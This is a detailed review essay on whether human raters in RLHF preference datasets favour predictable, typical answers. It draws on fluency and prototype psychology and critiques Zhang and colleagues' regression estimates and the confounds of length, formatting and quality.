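De Vries, Holland and colleagues (2010) reasoned that people welcome familiar things most when a situation seems unsafe. They had 16 students recall a happy or a sad event, played them music to maintain the mood, and showed them dot patterns. The sad students preferred prototypes of categories they had studied to prototypes of categories they hadn't, and smiled more at the studied ones. The happy students did neither. In a separate test, happy participants rated the prototypes as more familiar than sad participants did,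 so happiness had not stopped people from finding the patterns familiar. The preference result comes from only eight students in each mood and needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

Yoo and colleagues report that people in an exploratory frame of mind preferred atypical patterns to typical ones, and that consumers who want to feel unique prefer things that are harder to process. In a study of abstract art, the larger of two groups of viewers was most interested in works that seemed novel and complex, while the smaller group was more interested in works they felt able to understand.

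Yoo and colleagues explain such differences by people's epistemic goals, meaning what they want from knowing something. A person who wants a quick and certain conclusion should value ease, and one who wants to be surprised or puzzled should value difficulty. People can also care so much about a work's message that ease hardly matters. Many admire Picasso's *Guernica* for its opposition to war, even though its parts are hard to make out. The account is plausible but partly untested. For example, it predicts that people will like ambiguous art when they only have to think about it and dislike it when they must reach a clear conclusion, but the review lists no experiment on this.

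Winkielman, who helped develop the original theory, revised it in a later review with Jasko and Yoo (2025). They still conclude that people typically judge things more favourably when they are easy to process, but accept that people who value difficulty can also judge things more favourably when they are hard to process.

### Ease matters more when people can compare

In most of these experiments, the same person saw both easy and difficult items. Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, tested whether ease affects liking only when people can compare the two. They used simple line drawings of objects and animals, such as anchors, dogs and spoons, and covered some with visual noise to make them harder to see. In the first experiment, 32 people saw only clear drawings and another 32 saw only noisy ones. In the second, 33 people saw both kinds. Everyone rated how easy the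 drawings were to see, how much they liked them and how certain they were of their liking, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Noisy drawings | Clear drawings |
|---|---|---|
| *Different people saw each kind* | | |
| Felt ease | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Liking | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Certainty | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| *The same people saw both kinds* | | |
| Felt ease | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Liking | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Certainty | 6.0 | 6.3 |

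Clear drawings felt easier in both experiments, but people liked them more only in the second, where they saw both clear and noisy ones. A small sample is unlikely to be the only reason the first experiment found no effect. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +0.2 points for the advantage of clear drawings, while the advantage in the second experiment was a full point. Clear drawings scored higher in the second experiment than in the first and noisy ones scored lower, so being able to compare them seems to have affected the ratings of both.

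The researchers also varied how long each drawing stayed on the screen, from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Every participant saw drawings at all four durations, and in both experiments they liked drawings slightly more when they saw them for longer. This fits the idea that comparison matters, but the researchers never gave different durations to different people, so the only direct evidence for that idea comes from clarity. The two experiments used separate groups of volunteers, and those in the second were about eight years older on average.

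Certainty followed ease more consistently than liking did, although the difference between the separate groups in the first experiment was just short of significant. The result for liking is relevant to AI ratings because raters often compare two answers side by side. But Forster and colleagues varied how easy the drawings were to see, not how typical they were. They also say they can only speculate about more complex material.

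### What happens with text

Nearly all of this research used faces, shapes, drawings and other objects people can take in at a glance. An AI answer may run to several paragraphs, with an argument to follow and facts to check. Far fewer studies have used written passages, and the two closest to this case both complicate the idea that readers simply prefer what is easy.

In *An acquired taste*, Kao, Ryan and colleagues at Stanford University rewrote eight literary and non-literary passages to use more common words but less common combinations of words. Changing "dire straits" to "bad straits" would have this effect. People who read a lot of literature gave higher ratings to the original literary passages, while people who read little of it preferred the altered versions. Each group favoured text that was more predictable in one way and less predictable in another. What counts as familiar writing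 seems to depend on the reader, and a single measure of predictability could hide this difference.

Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson changed how easy a passage was to read without changing its words, by varying the font and, in some cases, the reader's facial expression. According to their abstract, which appears in the kitchen table math blog post *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), people in three studies judged hard-to-read text to be of higher quality when they thought its source aimed to inform than when they thought it aimed to entertain. Readers apparently expect serious writing to take some effort. If so, ease of reading might help a joke more than an explanation of tax law.

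Neither study directly tested whether people prefer prototypical writing, which would require varying how typical a passage is of its kind while holding its quality constant.

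## When a preference for typical answers is a bias, and how typicality is measured in text

Typical answers are often good. Most people who write about the capital of Australia name Canberra, so a base model assigns "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney", and a rater who prefers "Canberra" is right. A rater who usually picks the more typical answer may therefore have no bias.

Zhang and colleagues define typicality bias as the effect of typicality on a rating "holding the true utility fixed", where true utility means how well an answer does its job. Raters have the bias if they tend to give the more typical of two equally good answers the higher rating. The definition covers any reason for this preference, such as enjoying familiar phrasing, taking familiarity as a sign of truth, or skimming and picking whatever looks normal.

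In Zhang and colleagues' reward formula, α is the strength of the preference for typical answers. This preference is hard to separate from the effect of quality, because more typical answers also tend to be better.

### Why perfect raters would also favour typical answers

Quality influences ratings because raters try to reward it, and it also correlates with typicality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. A base model learns mainly from human writing. If it is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people write things, its more probable texts should be more like human writing, and people should tend to judge them better. Tan and colleagues therefore expect reward and probability to correlate whenever the reward reflects quality and the model is well calibrated. This correlation would appear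 even if raters judged only quality (α = 0).

Tan and colleagues took 50,000 answers from a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had gone through RLHF, and compared each answer's reward with its log-probability under the same model before RLHF. The rank correlation was 0.38. Some of this may reflect quality, and some may reflect a typicality bias that the reward model learned from its raters, but the correlation alone can't show how much comes from each.

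The correlation changed sign, to −0.93, when they compared large sets of answers instead of single ones. Sets with a higher average reward had a lower average log-probability. This follows from how RLHF works. In the ideal case, an answer's log-probability after training equals its log-probability before training, plus its reward divided by β, plus a constant. The average log-probability after training is nearly the same in every large sample from the trained model, so if the average reward is higher, the average log-probability before training has to be lower. That would happen whatever the raters liked, so this correlation doesn't measure their bias either.

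Length and style can also affect quality, typicality and ratings all at once. A longer answer may be better because it includes a detail the user needs. Raters may also reward length for its own sake, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that earlier studies found correlations between length and raters' choices in preference datasets. Longer texts also tend to have a higher log-likelihood per token, so length alone could make predictable answers win more often, even if raters had no preference for typicality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares language models, warns that the influence of style on votes is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

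Researchers can try to hold quality fixed by comparing only answers with the same quality score. Zhang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer, with raters' correctness scores as a proxy for true quality and their helpfulness scores as the reward. This approach can go wrong in two opposite ways.

Comparing answers with the same correctness score can overstate the bias towards typical answers, because the score is coarse and covers only part of quality. Two answers that both score 3 out of 4 may still differ in accuracy, and one may be clearer or more complete. If the better answer is usually also the more predictable one, an unbiased rater will seem to favour predictability.

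Comparing answers with equal correctness scores can also understate the bias, because typicality may inflate correctness scores too. Suppose an answer has quality *q* and typicality *t*, and raters give it *q* + *at* for correctness and *q* + *αt* for helpfulness. If two answers have the same correctness score but differ by 1 in typicality, the more typical one must be lower in quality by *a*. Its helpfulness score is then higher by only *α* − *a*. If typicality inflates both scores equally, the comparison finds no bias, however large the bias is.

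### Changing typicality without changing quality

An experiment would avoid these problems if it could change an answer's typicality without changing its quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried three methods of producing suitable material with Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They wanted pairs of very short stories on the same prompt, similar in length and quality but different in predictability, which they measured with a separate base model.

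When the researchers told Zephyr to write a story to which it would give a probability under 10%, its stories became slightly more predictable, if anything. They suspect that the model resorted to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be highly probable under a base model.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, lowered predictability in 19 of 20 pairs. The average drop was 0.77 in log-likelihood per token. But the two researchers also read four of the pairs without knowing which story was which. For coherence and completeness, they gave the high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and gave all four ordinary stories 5. In one high-temperature story, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map.

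The last method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The differences were much smaller, and in the four pairs with the widest differences, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2. The researchers read eight pairs and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are too few for firm conclusions, especially since the researchers chose four for being extreme. Still, a rater with the same preferences might be reacting to broken plots rather than unfamiliar ones. Any study that varies predictability has to show separately that its less predictable texts are still good.

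This is easier when quality depends only on one property that people can check. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) tests automatic scores for computer-generated images, using pairs in which one picture matches a description and the other is prototypical but wrong. Six people checked 900 of these pairs. They were told to judge only which picture matched the description better, and they could declare a tie. It is harder to decide which of two coffee jokes is better, because there is no description for them to match.

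### Evidence, taste or contamination

Whether a preference for typical answers is a fault also depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Coyne finds that research papers mix these roles, usually without defending or even distinguishing them.

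A preference for typical answers can be useful evidence about quality or a legitimate taste. It is contamination if it is unrelated to quality and the developers did not set out to collect it. Four invented cases show how the same choice can fall into any of these three categories.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. One answer gives the standard advice to cool it under running water, and another wrongly recommends raw egg white. A doctor who prefers the standard answer is judging its content, but a rater without medical training may prefer it only because it sounds familiar.

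Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people can be justified in judging a statement's truth by how easy it is to process. Repetition makes statements easier to process, so ease leads to the right answer more than half the time as long as most of the statements people have encountered were true. If 80% of the health advice a rater has read is sound, and advice feels familiar only because the rater has read it, familiar advice will be right about 80% of the time.

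However, people seem unable to tell whether a statement is easy to process because it is familiar or because it rhymes or is clearly printed. Familiarity is misleading when a false claim has spread widely. For example, many people have heard of putting butter on burns, which is a bad treatment. People can also learn to distrust ease. In an experiment by Unkelbach, some participants practised on a set of statements in which all the easily readable ones were false. They later judged easily readable statements less likely to be true than difficult ones.

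By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a rater who relies on familiarity has a typicality bias even when familiarity is good evidence. If both treatments for a burn were correct, this rater would still mark down the unusual one. A positive α therefore doesn't prove that raters are judging badly. They may be guessing sensibly about something they can't check, which may even make their ratings more accurate on average. Coyne recommends choosing expert raters for questions of fact, and experts should need to guess less.

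Suppose a rater finds the mugging joke and the espresso joke equally funny and picks the mugging joke because it is familiar. That is a bias if the developer asked which joke is funnier, but if the developer asked which one the rater prefers, there may be no wrong answer. Coyne argues that such an open question need not ask for evidence about anything, and that raters can answer it with authority. The preference is then a matter of taste, and it should count if the raters are representative of the public. But choosing a joke once doesn't express a wish to hear it every time, and the same rater might be very annoyed to get the mugging joke five times in a row.

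Typical wording can improve an answer by making it easier to understand. "Cancel by Friday", for example, is both more usual and clearer than "effect cancellation no later than Friday". If raters prefer it for its clarity, this is not typicality bias, because the two answers differ in quality. A study that controls only for factual correctness will count this preference as bias, so its measure of quality needs to include clarity. Researchers could check whether clarity explains the preference by testing how quickly and accurately people understand each version. If people understand both equally well and still prefer the usual phrase, the preference is either taste or contamination.

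Suppose a user writes in a minority dialect such as Scots, and the assistant replies correctly in the same dialect. A base model trained mostly on standard English will assign the reply a low probability, and raters who don't know the dialect will find it hard to read. The reply would be worse for a user who also found it hard to read, but this user doesn't, so the raters' low scores contaminate the preference data.

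Agreement among the raters would not reveal the problem, because raters from the same background share it. Coyne notes that agreement is a sensible check if raters are judging facts or applying the developers' standards, but not if they are meant to represent a population with different views. In that case, developers may need to give extra weight to raters from minority groups. If the raters' job is only to apply the developers' standards, and the developers want standard English everywhere, the low ratings follow the developers' policy, and any objection should be to that policy rather than to the raters.

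Coyne mainly recommends splitting the rating task into separate qualities and choosing the right role for each. For example, doctors could judge whether the advice about burns is correct, and a representative group of the public could judge its tone.

### What a base model's probabilities measure

Zhang and colleagues call log-likelihood under a base model a "tractable proxy" for typicality. A model trained to predict vast amounts of text should assign higher probability to more usual wording, and it can score any answer with little computation and no further human ratings. But a highly predictable text can still be an atypical example of its kind.

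Repetition is the simplest example of how a text can be predictable without being typical. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from well-written Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token, so a log-likelihood of −1.15 per token gives a perplexity of about 3.2. More predictable texts have lower perplexity. When the researchers repeated the last ten tokens of every text twelve more times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to about 5, and it didn't rise for any text.

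Typical texts can also be hard to predict. A typical detective story has a victim, a place and a set of clues that no model could predict, so a model may give low probabilities to many of its words even though the story has a familiar form.

Information theory defines "typical" differently. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) explains that a typical sample is one whose probability is close to average for its source. The most probable outcome usually isn't typical in this sense. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that one of them will practically always occur. Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, favours more probable text without limit, even text that is more predictable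 than nearly anything people write.

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) tested how well language models' probabilities match human judgements of typicality. One test examined whether models give higher probabilities to statements that assign typical members to a category than to statements about atypical ones. The other examined whether models more readily extend a new fact to the whole category when the fact is about a typical member. The match with people was only modest in both tests. The models were much weaker than today's, and the tests concerned things like birds and fruit, not whole answers, so the result is a reason to check the measure rather than reject it.

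### Other ways to measure typicality

The most direct way to measure how typical a text is of a category is to ask people. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) had about ten people rate each of 1,000 books from 0 to 100 for how typical it was of the mystery genre, based on a short description. The researchers then asked GPT-4 the same question 20 times per book and averaged its answers. The correlation between GPT-4's averages and people's average ratings was 0.92, and it was the same for a similar set of books and the romance genre.

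But half of the books in the mystery set were not mysteries, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Among the mysteries alone, the correlation was 0.76. This figure is more relevant to AI answers, because a rater comparing two coffee jokes already knows that both are coffee jokes. Le Mens and colleagues also found that some earlier models did very poorly, and they advise checking such measures against human ratings each time.

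Their previous method used a classifier, a program trained on 680,000 book descriptions to predict a book's genre. The measure of typicality was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a book was a mystery, whereas log-likelihood measures how probable the text itself is. A classifier gives weight to features that distinguish mysteries from other books, such as detectives, while log-likelihood is also higher for wording that is common everywhere. The classifier's scores had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.87 for all books and 0.67 for mysteries.

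Researchers can also measure how close an answer is to the average answer, an approach that resembles Rosch and Mervis's measure of family resemblance. To find the average, they can represent each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and average the embeddings. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) does this for words that people and models chose to complete 846 analogies, giving more weight to words that came up more often. The averages of two random halves of the human answers had a similarity of 0.898, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The closest model's average had a similarity of 0.825 to the human average.

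An answer could be far from the average human answer and still be good. Many of the completions that only models produced were valid and received higher ratings than the human ones. Closeness in an embedding space also may not match people's sense of typicality. Le Mens and colleagues found that the embeddings of an ordinary language model, without further training, matched human typicality ratings very poorly.

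For very short answers, researchers can measure typicality by counting. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) measures how typical a word is as a response to a cue by the share of people who give it. This method needs no language model, but people rarely write the same joke word for word, so someone would first have to decide which versions count as the same joke.

None of these methods measures how familiar an answer is to a particular rater. A joke's log-likelihood is the same for every rater, and a base model may have read the joke thousands of times when a rater has never heard it. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a joke about why a latte went to therapy. Its form is very common, so people might rate it as typical even if they are hearing it for the first time. Rated typicality should predict raters' choices best if they like the joke for its form, but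 detecting a preference for jokes they already know would require asking them what they have heard before. Kao and colleagues also found that frequent and infrequent readers of literature prefer different kinds of predictable wording, which is another reason not to rely on one number for everybody.

### Length, context and authorship

Log-likelihood per token also depends on things that have little to do with typicality, such as how much text comes before each token. The first few tokens of a text get low probabilities because the model has little context from which to predict them. The shorter the text, the more these tokens lower its average. One of the stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's main study consisted of the single word "Silence". Its log-likelihood per token was −6.2 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 500 for each token. A one-word story is unusual, but the value was low mainly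 because no earlier text indicated that a story was coming. The researchers fixed this by placing the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

The same effect makes longer texts look more predictable. In one of Wang, Deng and colleagues' examples, a ten-token sentence about the Roman emperor Nero has a perplexity of 188 and a longer one has 77. When one follows the other, the perplexity of the whole is 61, lower than either part's, because the first sentence helps the model predict the second. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that even putting a long string of nonsense words before a Chinese sentence reduced the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

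How a writer divides an answer into steps can affect its average log-probability more than its total length does. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, scored 16,000 solutions to mathematical problems. The first token of each step was usually hard to predict, since the argument could go in many directions. In an eight-token step that began with "But again", the first token had a log-probability of −6.69 and the average was −2.15. A 67-token step with the same opening words began at −5.48 but averaged −0.41, because its many later tokens were easy to predict.

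Methods that select solutions by log-likelihood therefore favoured solutions with long steps, whether or not those solutions were better. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the share of tokens that begin a step lowered the average log-likelihood, and subtracted that effect from each score. Adding total length to the regression made little difference. If the same holds for chat answers, a list of short points would look less typical than a paragraph with the same content. The study covered only mathematical reasoning, with solutions that often ran to thousands of tokens.

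The result also depends on whether researchers use the log-likelihood of the whole answer or the average per token. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the whole-answer total, but their test on HelpSteer uses the per-token average. Suppose one answer has 50 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −1.0, and another has 100 tokens with an average of −0.9. The longer answer is more predictable per token, but its total is lower, at −90 against −50. If raters like long answers and the analysis ignores length, using the average will tend to exaggerate typicality bias, while using the total will tend to hide it. Researchers can reduce the problem by including length in the analysis or by comparing only answers of similar length.

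Small changes in form can also have a large effect on perplexity. Removing only the last punctuation mark from the Wikipedia texts raised their average perplexity from 169 to 280, though few readers would find a text much less typical without its final full stop.

Finally, a model assigns high probability to its own writing. If a preference dataset contains answers from several models, the answers from a model closely related to the base model used to measure typicality will look especially typical. If that related model is also the best of the group, raters will seem to favour typical answers when they are only favouring good ones. Zhang and colleagues measured log-likelihood with base models from two developers, so their result is less likely to depend on one model's quirks.

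Two models can even give opposite results about which texts are more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed OLMo-2, another open model, through several stages of training. After training on example answers, OLMo-2 wrote stories that were 9.2% less surprising than its earlier ones, as measured by an unrelated base model. After further training on preference data, the gap shrank to 7.0%, so the stories had become slightly less predictable by that measure, but the same stories had become considerably more predictable when measured by OLMo-2's own final version.

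## Evidence from preference datasets

Nearly all the direct evidence that raters favour predictable answers comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, posted in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper mainly presents a way of prompting models for more varied answers, but it also tests existing preference datasets for typicality bias in two ways. One test compares answers with equal correctness scores, and the other counts how often raters preferred the more predictable answer.

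### From the formula to a test

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the reward that raters' choices imply for an answer A has three parts:

r_A = r_true(A) + αℓ_A + ε.

Here r_true(A) is the answer's true quality, ℓ_A is its log-likelihood under a base model, and ε is noise.

The noise term depends on the request alone, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two answers to the same request. If the answers are also equally good, the quality terms cancel too, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

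P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))).

The only unknown is then α, and a logistic regression can estimate it from a list of pairs and their winners.

### Pairs with equal correctness scores

To compare equally good answers, Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, each with two answers to the same request that had the same correctness score. They counted the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the winner, so no rater had to choose between the two directly. They calculated log-likelihoods per token with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

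Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness scores. This version adds the difference in correctness as a second predictor, so α measures the effect of predictability after controlling for that difference.

| Base model | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
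|---|---|---|---|
| *6,874 pairs with equal correctness* | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | +17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | +19 points |
| *28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness* | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | +28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | +29 points |

All four estimates are far too large to be due to chance. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival has a 59% probability of getting the higher helpfulness score. An answer one standard deviation less predictable has a 41% probability. The 17-point gain is the difference between these two cases. One standard deviation adds only about 9 points to an even chance, but a reader could easily take the 17 points for its effect because the paper mentions them right after the odds ratio per standard deviation.

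Dividing the natural logarithm of the published 1.42, which is 0.35, by a published α of 0.57 gives a standard deviation of about 0.6. When two answers differ by this much, each token of the more predictable one is on average about 1.8 times as probable as a token of the other.

In the invented example of the two coffee jokes, the log-likelihoods per token differed by 1 and the rewards by 0.8. With an α of 0.57, typicality would account for 0.57 points of the reward difference and quality for the remaining 0.23. But an α estimated from HelpSteer may not apply to jokes. Wang and colleagues report that the dataset's requests average about 2,500 characters and its answers about 500. Zhang and colleagues expect typicality bias to matter most for creative requests, but they give no separate estimate for them.

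They also don't explain how they handled pairs in which both answers had the same helpfulness score. Such pairs have no winner, and they must be common among answers with equal correctness, because helpfulness and correctness scores are so closely related. If the regression left them out, as this method normally requires, the 59% applies only to pairs with different helpfulness scores, and predictability would affect the outcome less often across all pairs with equal correctness.

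In the larger set of pairs, α is smaller but the odds ratio is higher. This is possible because answers in that set differ more in predictability. Their standard deviation, calculated as before, is about 1.3, twice that in the matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues call the adjusted effects "slightly smaller", which is true for a fixed difference in predictability but not for a difference of typical size.

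The larger set adds little independent support, since it includes the matched pairs. It also relies more heavily on the correctness scores. A regression can only control for correctness as raters scored it, and raters make mistakes. If predictable answers are more often correct, some of the effect of correctness that the scores don't capture will show up as an effect of predictability.

### How often the preferred answer was more predictable

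The second test covers more datasets but does not control for quality. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and calculated how often a base model assigned the higher likelihood to the preferred answer, which they call the typicality bias rate. They repeated the calculation with five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. If preference and likelihood were unrelated, the rate would be about 50%.

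| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Lowest and highest rate | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% | 58.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% | 58.8% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI models | 58.8–61.7% | 59.9% |

Only two of these datasets contain purely human judgements, and one of them, TL;DR, shows the weakest effect. Zhang and colleagues write that all the rates exceed 50% by 4 to 12 percentage points, but on TL;DR the excess is only 1.6 and 2.4 points for two of the five base models. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about ±2 points, so the 1.6-point result is compatible with no effect.

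UltraFeedback is evidence about GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from people's. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which AI judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did. A high rate in UltraFeedback or Skywork could therefore come from AI judges even if people had no such preference. In the version of their paper submitted to ICLR, Zhang and colleagues called the bias pervasive across "all human preference data". They omitted "all" from the public version but still described the bias as "pervasive" in their ICML abstract. Two human-rated datasets with quite different results, plus the original HelpSteer, are limited evidence for calling the bias pervasive.

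Even the HelpSteer2 figure of 59% may reflect little bias, because raters who cared only about quality could also favour predictable answers. The paper *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, so correctness alone explains about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. The 59% could simply mean that correct answers are somewhat more predictable to base models.

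Zhang and colleagues explain that they couldn't repeat their regression because most of the datasets lack separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. But HelpSteer2 has both, so they could have matched its answers on correctness to see whether the first result holds in a second human-rated dataset.

They also point out that larger base models give higher rates. Within a model family, the larger model's rate was higher in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other. Larger models may be better measures of typicality, or they may encode more knowledge and so assign higher probability to correct answers. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't hold quality constant.

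### Whether equal correctness means equal quality

The regression on matched pairs is better evidence, but answers with the same correctness score may still differ in quality. Raters may have misjudged some answers' correctness, and helpfulness also depends on qualities the score leaves out, such as clarity and tone. If the more predictable answers are usually the better ones, the estimates of α are too high.

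A modest hidden difference in quality could produce the whole effect. An answer one standard deviation more predictable would have to win 59% of the time on merit. By the usual calculation for a logistic regression, predictability explains only about 4% of the variation behind the choices in the matched pairs.

A few bad texts could create such a difference. Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of short stories, each with a more predictable and a less predictable story. Median coherence was about the same for both groups, but three of the less predictable stories scored 2 out of 5 or lower, compared with one of the more predictable stories.

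HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence (which includes clarity), complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues could have added these scores to the regression, but they would probably have made little difference, because correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness and all four scores together explain only 73.0%. HelpSteer answers were also mostly coherent, averaging 3.30 out of 4, so broken texts like those in the story experiment were probably uncommon.

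This makes it less likely that coherence or verbosity explains α, but it doesn't rule out errors in the correctness scores or the influence of qualities that HelpSteer doesn't score, such as tone. The matching could also have made α too small, if familiarity inflated the correctness scores as well.

### Length and formatting

Zhang and colleagues describe no control for length or formatting in either test. Because longer texts tend to look more predictable per token, raters' preference for longer answers could be mistaken for typicality bias.

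Votes on Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models, suggest that length could affect users' choices enough to matter. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 of these comparisons. They had an AI model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated the effects of accuracy, length, lists, headings, bold text, tone and other features together. Accuracy had the largest effect, but when two answers were equally accurate, one that was a standard deviation longer than the other won about 60% of the time.

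That is about the same as the 59% that Zhang and colleagues attribute to typicality. If HelpSteer's raters liked length as much as Arena's users do, and longer answers were much more predictable, length could account for a good part of α. But the two groups had different tasks. Arena's users vote on answers to their own requests, with no instructions, while HelpSteer's raters were paid to score answers to other people's requests.

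Human raters also don't always favour longer answers by much. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset, Oprea and Bâra found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at about 956 characters against 940. In HelpSteer2, length had a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness. Even if length had a correlation of 0.5 with predictability, such a weak link between length and helpfulness would raise the typicality bias rate to only about one point above 50%, and the observed rates were 6 to 11 points above. This estimate is rough because the published correlation covers all answers, and length may matter more between two answers to the same request.

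The original HelpSteer, on which the estimates of α are based, is more open to the objection. Its raters' verbosity scores correlated with helpfulness at 0.26, compared with 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Verbosity scores added almost nothing once correctness was known, but they record raters' impressions rather than token counts.

Adjusting for length also has a drawback, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. *JudgmentBench* (2026) produced outputs at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. In 99.3% of comparisons the better output was also the longer one, and human judges picked it 66.9% of the time. The study then reversed the length difference and had returning judges compare the pairs again, but it still could not separate a bias towards length from a response to real quality. If HelpSteer's longer answers were better because they contained more, a regression that adjusted for length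 would remove some of that quality along with any bias. It would be safest to report α both with and without the adjustment. Length would hardly matter if the two figures were close, but if they were far apart, it would be impossible to tell from the data which was right.

Formatting is harder to rule out, because HelpSteer has no score for it. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena's users care about style as well as accuracy, and that they differ in how much they like features such as tables. It is unclear how these preferences would affect α, because headings and stock opening phrases are easy to predict, but the first words of each new list item are often hard to predict. Researchers could easily test this objection by counting headings, lists and bold phrases in the text.

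### The psychology behind the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on four ideas from psychology: mere exposure, processing fluency, the availability heuristic and schema congruity theory. The availability heuristic is the tendency to think something is more likely when it comes to mind easily. Schema congruity theory predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already expect.

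None of these concerns how typical something is of its category. The availability heuristic concerns estimates of how likely or common something is, not how much people like it. Experiments on category typicality, such as those with dot patterns, would fit the name "typicality bias" better, but they would also weaken the prediction, because Vogel and colleagues found that people liked typical members of an unpleasant category less than atypical ones.

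This objection doesn't affect the estimates. If α is positive after properly controlling for quality, raters have a bias, whatever its cause. The measurement also fits the cited research better than it fits the name. A base model gives high probability to wording that is common in its training text, and readers have probably seen such wording often and find it easy to process. Log-likelihood is a plausible, if indirect, measure of exposure and fluency.

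The bias that Zhang and colleagues estimate is better described as a preference for predictable text than as a preference for prototypes in Rosch's sense. HelpSteer's raters never judged how typical an answer was of its kind, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether their log-likelihoods matched such judgements. Raters may also prefer answers that people perceive as typical, but nobody has measured that in preference data.

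### Replications and related studies

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of the estimates of α. No published study appears to relate people's ratings of AI answers to the answers' predictability while controlling for length. The idea has still been influential, and some later papers treat the finding as established while adding no new data on the bias. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) states that Zhang and colleagues "identified" the bias as a root cause of mode collapse, and mentions no doubts about the evidence.

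Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest to the missing analysis, but their judges were AI models. They showed 200 pairs of very short stories to each of seven versions of two open models, taken from different stages of training. For each version, they estimated how its choice of the better story varied with the difference in the two stories' predictability, holding length fixed. All four versions of OLMo-2 leaned towards the more predictable story, while all three versions of the other family, Zephyr and its base model, leaned towards the less predictable one. Only the result for OLMo-2's base model was statistically distinguishable from zero.

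That preference was also weak. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 in log-likelihood per token, which changed the base model's probability of choosing the more predictable one by about 2.3 percentage points. An α of 0.57 would imply a change of 5.7 points for the same difference. The comparison is loose, because small AI models judging stories may behave very differently from people scoring helpfulness. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of the writer's training, so the judges may have been reacting to something else that changed between stages.

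In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from a model trained to reason before answering and one from an ordinary model. All the stories had a target length of about 500 words, and the researchers measured their perplexity with Llama 3.1 70B.

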